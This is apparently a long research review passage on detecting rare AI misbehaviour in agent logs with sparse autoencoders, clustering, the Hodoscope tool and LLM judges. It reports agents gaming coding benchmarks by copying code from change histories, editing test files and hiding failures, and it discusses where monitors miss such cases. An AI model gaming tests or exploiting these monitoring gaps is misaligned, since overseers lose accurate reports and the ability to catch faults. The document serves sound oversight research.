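Sparse autoencoders let an analyst group outputs by a chosen property, such as reasoning style, but the groups are not reliably cleaner than those from dense embeddings. Like the summaries in Clio, sparse autoencoders can keep outputs from being grouped mainly by the subject of the task. Summaries have to be regenerated for each new question, while a sparse autoencoder records thousands of concepts in a single pass, and the analyst can choose among them later.

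### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A single number in that list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite the list in terms of separate features, called latents. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

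a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, a holds one value for each latent, and σ sets negative or small values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from a. There are more latents than entries in x, but training keeps most of them at zero for any given token. One way to do this is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σaᵢ

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises latent activity. Instead of using the second term, Park and colleagues keep only the n × k largest latent values across a batch of n inputs, so that each input has k active latents on average.

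Suppose x had only two numbers, one for deletion and one for log files, and a text about deleting log files gave x = (2, 2). A "deletion" latent along (1, 0) and a "log files" latent along (0, 1) could rebuild x with an activation of 2 each, or 4 in total. A single "deleting log files" latent along (0.71, 0.71) could do so with an activation of 2.83. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is smaller with the single, more specific latent. An SAE with room for many latents will therefore tend to learn specific latents for common combinations.

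A language model usually labels each latent by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't. To test whether latents have a recognisable meaning, Park and colleagues showed a language model nine passages that strongly activated a latent and one that didn't activate it. The model found the odd one out 86% of the time when about 32 latents were active per passage and 76% of the time with 128, compared with 10% for guessing. More active latents preserved more of the original information but made each one harder to interpret. The test used only the strongest activations, so it gives little evidence about what weak activations mean.

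### From latents to one vector per text

Jiang, Sun and colleagues outlined a way to analyse text with SAE latents in an August 2025 post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, and developed it in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They pass each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and pass its activations through an SAE with 65,536 latents, which the company Goodfire had trained on a million chatbot conversations. They keep each latent's highest activation across the text's tokens, which gives one sparse vector per text, the SAE embedding. The method needs only the text, so it also works on outputs from models whose internals are not available.

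Taking a latent's maximum activation across a text's tokens, rather than its average, keeps brief events detectable in long texts. If a latent has an activation of 8 on one token out of 2,000 and zero on the rest, its maximum is 8 and its average is 0.004. But the maximum doesn't distinguish a text that mentions something once from one that mentions it throughout.

To cluster texts, Jiang, Sun and colleagues reduce each value to present or absent and compute the Jaccard similarity of every pair. They can first filter the latents, keeping only those whose labels resemble a phrase such as "step by step reasoning". Take three invented agent reports and the latents that might be present in each:

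- P hides a failed software test: Python code, software tests, error messages, bullet points, claims success, ignores a problem.
- Q admits a failed software test: Python code, software tests, error messages, bullet points, admits failure, apologises.
- R hides a gap in a sales report: sales figures, spreadsheets, quarterly results, bullet points, claims success, ignores a problem.

P and Q share four of the eight latents present in either, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.50. P and R share three of nine, so theirs is about 0.33. The next comparison uses only the latents about how the agent reports its results, which are the last two on each line.

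| Pair | All latents | Filtered latents |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q (same task, different behaviour) | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0/4 = 0 |
| P and R (different task, same behaviour) | 3/9 = 0.33 | 2/2 = 1 |

Filtering makes R the nearest neighbour of P. The analyst doesn't need to know that agents hide failures, only that the way they report results is worth examining. A classifier requires more prior knowledge, but the analyst still has to think of the property. Many texts have none of the chosen latents, so filtering leaves their vectors empty and they overlap with no other text. Lack of overlap is a general weakness of sparse vectors, and filtering makes it much worse.

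The final step is spectral clustering, which treats the texts as a network in which more similar texts have stronger links. In the usual version, the program computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where S is the table of similarities, D holds each text's total similarity to all texts, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give each text k coordinates, and k-means then groups the texts by those coordinates. This tends to produce groups with little of their total similarity going to texts outside, a share known as conductance.

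Small groups do badly on conductance. Suppose texts have a similarity of 0.5 to others in their group and 0.4 to everything else. In a collection of 1,000, a group of 500 has a conductance of 200/450, or 44%, while a group of 20 has 392/402, or 98%. A rare behaviour therefore has to be much more distinctive than a common one to get its own group. The method also needs a similarity for every pair of texts, so with a million outputs a team would have to work with a sample or keep only the strongest links.

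### What the groups looked like

The most favourable test used 960 news paragraphs that a language model wrote to vary independently in topic (four kinds), sentiment (two), time frame (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). For each property, Jiang, Sun and colleagues had a language model suggest phrases, then kept the 100 latents whose labels were most similar to each phrase. They report that the filtered SAE embeddings separated the paragraphs by each property more precisely than the alternatives, which mostly grouped them by topic. This is good evidence that filtering can change which property the groups reflect. But the properties were known in advance and the paragraphs were written to display them, so the paragraphs are easier to separate than real logs.

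A second test used 1,000 unlabelled worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Jiang, Sun and colleagues kept the 500 latents closest to "step by step reasoning". They compared the result with an ordinary dense embedding and with an instruction-tuned one, which can be given a written instruction to represent the reasoning style.

To score each group, they gave a language model only the groups' descriptions and asked it to assign every solution to one of them. A group's accuracy is the share of its solutions that the model assigned to it. With three groups, random guessing would give 0.33.

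| Representation | What the groups followed | Accuracy of the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | Content (time and speed, money, counting) | 0.42, 0.94, 0.98 |
| Instruction-tuned embedding | Content (time, money, counting) | 0.52, 0.98, 0.88 |
| Filtered SAE embedding | Style ("first... then", "so" and "since", plain calculation) | 0.75, 0.55, 0.73 |

The SAE groups were less clean on average, at 0.68 compared with 0.78 for the dense embedding. However, the SAE gave control over which property the groups were based on, which the instruction-tuned embedding did not, even when given an instruction to do so. The lower accuracy may come partly from the property itself, because one solution can contain both "then" and "so", whereas a problem about money is usually not also about speed.

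This accuracy depends on the descriptions as well as the groups. A vague description can be matched to solutions from other groups, which raises its own score and lowers theirs. The model is instructed not to simply pick the most generic description, but that may not remove the problem.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues also tested whether the style groups form clusters in the dense embedding. They compared each group's conductance there with that of random samples of the same size. Conductance was 15 to 46 standard deviations below random for the content groups, but only 2 to 4 below for the style groups. Clustering the dense embeddings would probably have missed the style groups, although a low-quality grouping would also score close to random.

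A separate test shows more directly that latents contain information dense embeddings lose. Jiang, Sun and colleagues used 10,000 chatbot responses to train classifiers that predict from a response's dense embedding whether each latent is present. The hardest latents to predict included one for command-line arguments and flags, whose label fitted its activations well. Losing this information can matter when monitoring agent logs, because a flag can determine whether a command lists files or deletes them.

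Film descriptions gave weaker results. With all latents, the SAE grouped descriptions by their opening words, such as "A" or "An" in one group and "The story of" in another. When the filter targeted how characters were described, the five groups had accuracies of 0.36, 0.34, 0.71, 0.17 and 0.40. Guessing would give 0.20, so one group did worse than chance. The instruction-tuned embedding scored between 0.34 and 0.87, but mostly grouped the films by genre.

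SAE and dense groups had similar accuracy on chatbot prompts, chatbot responses and the Pile (a varied collection of web and other text), but accuracy varied more among the SAE groups. With responses split into 50 groups, the SAE groups included "Identifying Capital Cities", with an accuracy of 1.00, and "Presenting Code Snippets on Request", with an accuracy of 0.005. Another SAE group contained repetitive or malformed text, which a monitoring team would want to see, but its accuracy was only 0.30. Dense embeddings also produced at least one behavioural group, in which the assistant expressed confusion and asked for clarification. Its accuracy was 0.99, so finding behaviour doesn't always require an SAE.

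Jiang, Sun and colleagues tried filtering on tweets with known sentiment or emotion labels, but found no combination of phrases and number of latents that recovered the labels. Dense embeddings failed too. One reason they give is that an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, not to measure similarity. If it has many latents for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, differences between sad texts can outweigh the difference between sadness and surprise. The same could happen with honesty if the SAE has dozens of latents for apologies and one for concealment. Giving rare latents more weight, as Park and colleagues do in search, might not solve this, because rarity has no connection to harm.

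### Comparing collections and searching for a property

An analyst can also use SAE embeddings without forming groups. To compare two collections, Jiang, Sun and colleagues calculate the difference in the share of texts in which each latent occurs. They then relabel the latents with the largest differences and have a language model check the resulting claims. They found, for example, that Grok-4 asked for clarification more often than nine other models. In their comparison of several models, this method used 3.5 million tokens to find differences, while having a language model compare the responses directly used more than 25 million.

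Jiang, Sun and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated and gave it 2,000 programming tasks. Signs of structured thinking were 19 percentage points more common than without the message. But telling the model it was deployed in production also made step-by-step breakdowns 18 points more common, so the result doesn't show that the model behaves better only when it expects a test.

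This kind of comparison can reveal a change that nobody predicted, if the change is common enough. Jiang, Sun and colleagues ignored latents whose frequency differed by less than three percentage points. The telltale command in Zhong and colleagues' coding example appeared in about 2% of actions, so a latent for that command alone would have been ignored even if the command never appeared in the other collection. A lower threshold would include it, but would also include more chance differences.

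Pairs of latents can expose rarer patterns. Jiang, Sun and colleagues looked for latents that occur together more often than chance, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[P(i and j) / (P(i) × P(j))] / −ln P(i and j)

The score is 0 for latents that occur independently and 1 for latents that occur only together. A test collection of 10,000 texts included small planted sets with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis. The method found relevant pairs even when the planted texts made up 0.1% to 1% of the collection. A language model that read the same kind of collection in batches of 1,000 found most of the combinations only some of the time.

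However, the score is low when one half of a rare pair is common. If emojis occur in 5% of texts and Croatian in 0.1%, always with emojis, the NPMI is ln 20 / ln 1,000, or 0.43, well below this test's cutoff of 0.8. The pair would need a more specific emoji latent to pass. There are also about two billion possible pairs of latents. Jiang, Sun and colleagues recognised the planted pairs by searching the labels for words such as "Croatian", but a monitoring team would have to read the list without knowing what to expect.

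The same approach revealed a quirk in the training data for Tülu 3, an open language model. Prompts with maths, lists or formulas were associated with responses containing "hope", because many of those responses included the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tests on new prompts confirmed that Tülu 3 had learned to write this sentence, even in answers to some coding questions. The quirk is harmless, and a search for repeated phrases might also have found it, but this approach found it without anyone specifying it in advance.

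For search, the analyst describes a property, and the program ranks texts by the activations of latents with matching labels. This helped most in finding texts that have a property rather than texts that discuss it. When the query described a model stuck in a loop, a dense embedding returned a response about corrupted memory, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. On a score that is 1 when all relevant texts come first, the SAE reached 0.53 for this query, compared with 0.13 for a dense search that used example phrases from a language model. The SAE's average lead across all queries was much smaller, with scores of 0.42 against 0.37 for chatbot responses and 0.41 against 0.33 for reasoning traces. On user prompts, the dense search did better.

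### When latents split, go silent or have the wrong label

SAEs often divide one concept among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that this also happens in SAEs trained on dense text embeddings. In the three-report example, suppose "claims success" splits into "claims that tests passed" and "claims that a report is complete". P and R then share only one of three filtered latents, and their similarity falls from 1 to 0.33. Selecting both latents with the filter doesn't help, because Jaccard similarity treats them as unrelated.

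Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption in 2024, in which a general latent stays inactive where a more specific one covers the same concept. This happens because, as in the two-number example, the "deleting log files" latent can make the "deletion" latent unnecessary. A reviewer who searches for "deletion" would then find deleted photos and emails but miss the deleted logs. Such gaps are worse than random errors because the search may miss every text of that kind.

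Labels can also be wrong or slightly off. For the query "the model's response is brief", the best-matching latent in Jiang, Sun and colleagues' search had a label about instructions that request brief responses, and the search did worse than dense search. A filter also chooses latents by label, so it drops a useful one if its label is poor. Jiang, Sun and colleagues found that labels were about equally reliable on chat responses, biology abstracts and the Pile. But they tested only latents present in more than 10% of texts, so the result doesn't cover the rare ones that monitoring may depend on.

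A concept with no latent is harder to recover. When Jiang, Sun and colleagues repeated their planted-pattern test with a smaller SAE of about 16,000 latents, they found none of the combinations. No label in that SAE mentioned Croatian or even Slavic languages.

Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features" from its SAE, which is a serious concern for safety work. Jiang, Sun and colleagues found labels for 61,521 latents and suggest that the removals may explain why the other 4,015, or 6%, had none. An analyst can't filter for an unlabeled latent, and the unlabeled ones may include some of the most relevant to misconduct.

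Search results on the Pile are consistent with this worry. For sexually explicit text, the SAE scored 0.06 and the dense search scored 0.44. For hostile language, they scored 0.18 and 0.46. These were two of the SAE's three largest losses on the Pile, but nobody tested whether the removals caused them. The SAE still had a latent for sexually explicit stories, so poor coverage or labelling could also explain the losses. A monitoring team could avoid the removals by training its own SAE or using an openly published one, but the open SAEs that Jiang, Sun and colleagues tried, which were for the much smaller Gemma 2 models, generally did worse.

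Text length causes a more practical problem. Goodfire's service accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so Jiang, Sun and colleagues used only shorter texts. An average coding session in *TraceDance* would have to be cut into about 30 pieces. Taking each latent's maximum activation over all the pieces is easy, but the reader model would process each piece separately and could not relate an early instruction to a later action. Long texts also activate more latents. If one text activates 500 latents and another activates only 50 of those 500, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.10. The 2,048-token limit is specific to the service, but this effect of length would remain with a different reader model.

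### Tests against simple baselines

A readable label doesn't prove that an SAE has learned a meaningful concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions that had either the latents' directions or their activation patterns fixed to random values. For interpretability, the random versions scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs scored 0.90. For detecting known properties, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. In a separate test on synthetic data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, even though the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

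These results weaken the claim that latents are the concepts a model uses. A latent is still useful for grouping texts if it responds consistently to something a reviewer can recognise, whether or not it corresponds to a real component of the reader model's reasoning. But if random directions give latents that are almost as easy to interpret, they might also give groups that are almost as good. Jiang, Sun and colleagues compared their groups with those from other embeddings but not with those from a randomised SAE, so their clustering results don't show how much the SAE's training contributes.

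Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations with labelled examples, are a strong alternative to SAEs for detecting known behaviours. Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that SAE features offered little advantage for this task across 113 datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new SAE design on the same datasets and found only marginal improvements over existing SAEs. A team that already has labelled examples of a behaviour therefore has little reason to use an SAE to detect it. The case for SAEs is stronger in exploration, where the team has no labels and wants a large set of readable candidates.

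### Topic models and fixed questions

Feature splitting matters less if an analyst merges related latents before using them. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, do this with an SAE trained on embeddings of whole texts. They learn which words go with each latent, average those words' vectors, and use k-means to merge the latents into any number of topics without retraining the SAE. They report topics that are more coherent than those from strong existing methods and still varied. Coherence measures whether a topic's words fit together, so it doesn't show whether the topics capture behaviour. Merging by word vectors could also join opposites such as "accept" and "refuse", as latent semantic analysis can.

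Girrbach and Akata also give a theoretical reason to treat latents as themes. Suppose a text's embedding is a sum of topic directions, each multiplied by a strength, plus random noise. If many small contributions build up each topic's strength and the topics are independent, the most probable strengths minimise

‖x − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β × Σaᵢ

where W holds the topic directions, a the strengths and σ² the variance of the noise. This is the SAE objective with different constants. On this view, a text is a mixture and doesn't have to belong to one group. A report with activations of 6 for software tests, 3 for error messages and 1 for concealment would be 60%, 30% and 10% about those themes. K-means would probably place it with other reports on software tests, but a reviewer could still retrieve every text with some weight on concealment.

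A simpler way to get readable coordinates is to choose the questions in advance. In 2024, Benara and colleagues proposed embeddings in which each coordinate is a language model's answer to a fixed question about the text. With the questions "Does the agent claim success?" and "Does it leave out a problem?", P and R both get (1, 1) and Q gets (0, 0). There are no latents to split or mislabel, and the analyst knows what each coordinate is supposed to measure. But the language model can answer incorrectly, and the vectors leave out anything the questions don't cover.

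An SAE covers far more properties than a language model asked about specific ones, but its latents are less reliable. To compare collections of text, Jiang, Sun and colleagues use latents to find properties that might differ, then have a language model check each text for them. A monitoring team could do the same with a suspicious group by turning its most distinctive latents into questions and having a language model answer them for every output in the log, including those that the clustering placed in other groups.

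## Can clustering find rare misbehaviour that nobody has defined?

Clustering can find misbehaviour that nobody has defined if that misbehaviour makes up about 1% or more of the actions in one set of runs and is much less common in another. Nobody has yet shown that clustering can find misbehaviour at a rate of a few cases per 100,000.

### Fifty bad outputs in a million

Suppose a log of a million outputs contains 50 bad ones, a share p of 0.005%. Someone who reads n outputs at random has a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ of missing every bad one. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so the reader must read about 60,000 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That assumes the reader recognises every bad output they read. If readers caught only 80% of faults, as *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026)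 assumes, the number would rise to about 75,000.

Harmful outputs can be this rare in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The 74% may be too high because a language model judged the answers, and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

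Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to estimate such rates. They sample from a version of the model that they have pushed towards harmful answers, then give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But the method needs a judge with criteria for harm set in advance, so it can't discover new kinds of danger.

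Now suppose a clustering method divides the million outputs into 1,000 groups of 1,000. If all 50 bad outputs are in one group, a reviewer who reads 59 outputs from that group will probably see at least one of them. But the reviewer has to know which group to open. Reading 59 from every group would mean reading 59,000 outputs, almost as many as random sampling would require. The chance of finding a bad output in any given group also falls quickly when the bad outputs are spread over several groups.

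| Groups with bad outputs | Bad outputs in each | Chance of seeing one in 59 outputs from such a group | Outputs to read there for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 96% | 57 |
| 5 | 10 | 46% | 258 |
| 10 | 5 | 26% | 450 |
| 50 | 1 | 6% | 950 |

Clustering alone can reduce how much a reviewer has to read if the bad outputs form a small group with few other outputs in it. For example, if 50 of the 60 outputs in a group are bad, two chosen at random will include at least one bad output 97% of the time. A reviewer could then check 1,000 groups by reading two outputs from each, or 2,000 in total. If the bad outputs are mixed into larger groups, the reviewer needs some other sign of where to look first.

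### How Hodoscope decides where to look

Zhong and colleagues get that sign from comparison. Hodoscope looks for actions that are more common in one set of runs than in others, such as one model's runs compared with other models' runs on the same tasks. It works in six steps:

1. **Split.** It divides each run into single actions, which are calls to a tool together with the tool's reply.
2. **Summarise.** A language model describes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for its likely reason. The instructions forbid file names and other details of the project, and require the summary to mention any failure.
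3. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
4. **Map.** t-SNE places all the actions on one two-dimensional map. Hodoscope temporarily copies actions from the smaller sets so that the largest set doesn't determine the layout.
5. **Compare.** For each set of runs, it puts a smooth bump, called a kernel, on every action and adds the bumps up. This gives the set's density f at any point of the map.
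6. **Rank.** It suggests an order in which to read the actions.

With K sets of runs, the density difference for set g at point p is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of the other sets' densities at p) / (K − 1)

Suppose one model's density at one point on the map is 0.30, and two other models have densities of 0.02 and 0.04 there. The other two average 0.03, so the difference is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, and the map shows the area in red. If all three had a density of 0.30, the difference would be zero.

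The first action in the reading order is the one with the largest difference. After that, Hodoscope repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × distance from xᵢ to the nearest action already picked

xᵢ is the action's position on the map. The weight w runs from 0.1 to 1 where set g is overrepresented and from 0 to 0.1 where it is underrepresented. An action with weight 0.9 at distance 0.5 scores 0.45, and one with weight 0.2 at distance 2 scores 0.40. The distance term keeps the reviewer from reading near-copies of the same action one after another.

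Most of the cost comes from the summaries. Zhong and colleagues spent about $35 on 11,855 actions. At that rate, a million actions would cost roughly $3,000.

### The flaw in Commit0

Commit0 is a coding benchmark in which an agent has to rewrite a real software project after most of its code has been removed. The agents' copies of the projects still included the full change history, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and noticed a cluster of commands for reading this history that was unusually common in MiniMax-M2.5's runs. They report that finding it took less than ten minutes of reading, though they had built the tool themselves.

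OpenHands, which includes Commit0 in its public ranking of coding agents, then removed the history and reran the benchmark. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) gives the scores and running times before and after the repair.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
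| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All the scores are multiples of 6.25 points, apart from rounding, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to solving three, and each of the other models lost two, which could be ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek's model also became faster, although losing a shortcut should have slowed it down. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because Zhong and colleagues found copied code in its runs, and its running time nearly quadrupled.

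This is the best evidence that comparing sets of runs can reveal a problem nobody had defined. Clustering alone has also found unexpected faults, as in Dar's case studies from Taxi, but most of those were technical failures rather than cheating.

### How soon a reviewer reaches the first bad action

Zhong and colleagues measured reading effort by the rank of the first confirmed case, which is how many actions a reviewer must read, in the suggested order, to reach one that is itself misbehaviour. They used Commit0 and two other tests with known exploits. The coding tasks in ImpossibleBench have no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating. In the iQuest test, a faulty setup of the SWE-bench coding benchmark let the model iQuest-Coder read official fixes in the change history.

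| Test | Runs searched | Compared with | Counted as misbehaviour | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5, 940 actions | 14 other models | Using the change history | 17.3% |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks, 26,375 actions | GPT-5 on the original tasks | Editing a test file | 1.1% |
| iQuest | iQuest-Coder, 4,006 actions | 4 other models | Reading the change history | 3.3% |

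They repeated each measurement ten times, using a random half of the actions and a new map each time. They also removed parts of Hodoscope one at a time to see which mattered. The next table gives the average rank of the first confirmed case, with the standard deviation where they report one.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Without comparison between sets | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
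| Without any density weighting | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| With cheaper language models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN variant | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

Hodoscope reached a bad action 6 to 23 times sooner than reading in random order, mostly because of density weighting. Without that weighting, Hodoscope picks actions that are far apart on the map, which on average did worse than random order in all three tests. There were only ten repetitions and the results varied widely, so picking distant actions may not really be worse than random order, but it clearly doesn't help.

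The comparison between sets is central to the method, but removing it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the results varied so much that the average of 62 is uncertain. On Commit0 and iQuest, starting with the densest areas of the target model's own map worked about as well. This is probably because the exploits were among the most common things those models did, which would not be true of rare misbehaviour.

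Summaries made a tenfold difference on iQuest, where Hodoscope did no better than random order without them. This directly supports the view that raw text groups actions by project, while summaries can group them by purpose. Summaries made much less difference on the other two tests, and that difference was small compared with the variation between repetitions.

The HDBSCAN variant used the same summaries and map. It clustered the comparison runs, then ranked the target model's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. On iQuest it reached the first bad action at rank 87 on average, compared with 29 for random order and 3 for Hodoscope. It did this poorly even though Zhong and colleagues had chosen its minimum cluster size using the correct answers, which a real reviewer wouldn't have. Their explanation is that one-off oddities and actions from a pattern specific to the target model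 can both fit the clusters poorly, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between them.

Accounting data show the same weakness. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) tested detectors on 102,429 ledger entries, 850 of them anomalous. For five of the detectors, 96 to 99 of the 100 entries ranked most suspicious were legitimate but involved rarely used accounts. A nearest-neighbour detector did better, with 17 anomalies in its top 100, compared with about one in a random sample of that size. In text collections, such a detector may also rank antihubs as suspicious, although they can be isolated for reasons unrelated to behaviour.

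The HDBSCAN result is evidence against ranking actions as outliers, but it doesn't rule out ordinary clustering. A reviewer could instead cluster all the actions together and inspect the clusters in which the target model is most overrepresented. If a cluster contained 2% of the target model's actions and 0.05% of the other models' actions, the target model would be overrepresented by a factor of 40. Zhong and colleagues don't report testing this simpler method, so it's unclear how much their density calculation adds to it.

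The rank of the first case also does not reflect the work of recognising misbehaviour among harmless actions. Of the first 20 actions that Hodoscope suggested, an average of 5.6 were confirmed misbehaviour on Commit0, but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on iQuest. When a model looks at the change history once, it can seem routine, as it did to the judge in Zhong and colleagues' example. The reviewer may become suspicious only after noticing that one model does it far more than the others.

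No independent test of how much reading Hodoscope requires appears to have been published. Neubig's rerun confirms the flaw in Commit0, but not the rankings. The two rediscoveries are weaker evidence than the Commit0 finding because Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, and the summary instructions were tuned on harmless actions from it.

### What the comparison assumes

Hodoscope needs a comparison set in which the misbehaviour is rare or absent. If every model cheats equally often in the same way, the density difference is zero. Comparing against many models makes this less likely. If four of the 14 other models on Commit0 had used the change history as often as MiniMax-M2.5, the average difference would still have been 10/14, or 71%, of its full size. Comparing a model only with its predecessor is riskier, because the two may have learned the same misbehaviour from similar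 training.

The misbehaviour also has to look different from ordinary work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes a run, because it looks like ordinary text and tool use. If an agent runs a test, sees it fail and leaves the failure out of its report, the omission has no point on Hodoscope's map, which shows only tool calls. Such cases are also difficult for language-model judges. *Structural Baselines Matter* cites a study of agents that falsely claimed success, in which the best AUROC across five judges and five prompting strategies was 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a random bad run a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

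All three tests involved coding, and simple rules could identify the misbehaviour once someone knew about it. This made the ranks easy to measure, but a keyword search for the history command would also have found the exploits on Commit0 and iQuest. It is unknown how well Hodoscope finds misbehaviour without such a marker, like subtly biased advice.

The tested behaviours were also far more common than 50 in a million. The rarest made up 1.1% of actions, about 225 times that rate. If M of N actions are bad, a reviewer reading in random order reaches the first bad one at rank (N + 1)/(M + 1) on average, which is about 19,600 for 50 in a million. If Hodoscope's largest reduction in reading, 23-fold, also applied at that rate, the first bad output would be at about rank 850.

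But the saving would probably be smaller, because the density estimate blurs small clusters. Hodoscope's kernels narrow slowly as actions are added, in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of actions. If a million actions are spread evenly over a round map, the density at each point is effectively an average over about 2,200 of them. Fifty bad actions at one spot would raise the density there by about 2%, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce between two sets of runs with the same underlying behaviour. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in only one or a few runs may not form a visible cluster.

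### From discovery to judges

Hodoscope leaves the verdict to a person because language-model monitors often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuse for cheating, according to *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, the post announcing it. The developers suggest this may happen because agents and monitors have similar training.

Judges that look for named faults have a different advantage because they can check every run. Mohl and colleagues built such judges for four kinds of benchmark flaw and compared them with human reviewers. When checking for runs in which the agent could access the answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 70% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 16% of the other runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 42% and 5% respectively. The judges did find real flaws, including agents reading official fixes in the change history on SWE-bench Verified.

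These error rates would be unworkable for very rare misbehaviour. In a log of a million outputs, 50 of them bad, a judge with GPT-5.4's rates would produce about 35 correct flags and 160,000 false ones. A reviewer would have to read about 4,600 flagged outputs to find each bad one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more real cases.

Reviewers can combine discovery and judging by describing a new pattern they find in a sample, then having a judge or a simple rule search the whole log for it. *TraceDance* takes this approach. Its developers wrote specifications for the recurring problems they found and reviewed each one together with the cases it retrieved. One specification covers agents that repeat a failed action unchanged.

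Zhong and colleagues tested whether their discoveries improve judges. They picked six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's map of ImpossibleBench and added them to the instructions of four judges. AUC in the table is the same measure as AUROC. The last two columns give the share of cheating runs that each judge caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs.

| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Caught without examples | Caught with examples |
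|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges a little and made the strongest one much worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the strongest judge may have focused too narrowly on the patterns in the examples. Choosing a better judge improved detection far more than adding examples did.

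This test may underestimate the value of discovery, because the original instructions already defined editing tests as cheating. Examples should help most when a judge would otherwise miss the misbehaviour, but the only evidence for this is one judge that needed a description of the change-history exploit to detect it. Zhong and colleagues also didn't test other choices or numbers of examples, and a short written description might have avoided the harm to the strongest judge's performance.

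### Other searches without fixed categories

Several other methods published in 2026 also compare models, but use a language model to describe the differences. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) typically shows a language model 20 pairs of answers from two models and asks it to propose a difference. A second language model then uses the proposed difference to try to identify which model wrote each of a set of new answers. Hodoscope lacks this check on new data, since its density difference is a visual guide and not a statistical test. However, a behaviour that occurs in one answer in 1,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing in a model's 20 answers, so the first language model will rarely be able to propose it.

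*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method in which a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a program then embeds and clusters those differences. Because the clustered texts describe differences, the topic of the prompt should affect the clusters less. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares a model's changes in behaviour with examples from its training data. Clustering the similarities between the two revealed groups related to formatting, long-windedness and contaminated training examples, without a prior list of problems.

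Comparison also works with fixed categories. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' behaviour into ten main types of action and 120 detailed ones. For example, carrying out actions made up 29.5% of one coding agent's labelled behaviour and 17.3% of another's. Such counts are easier to check than a coloured map. But the categories describe ordinary work, so copying code from the change history would probably be labelled as retrieving information.

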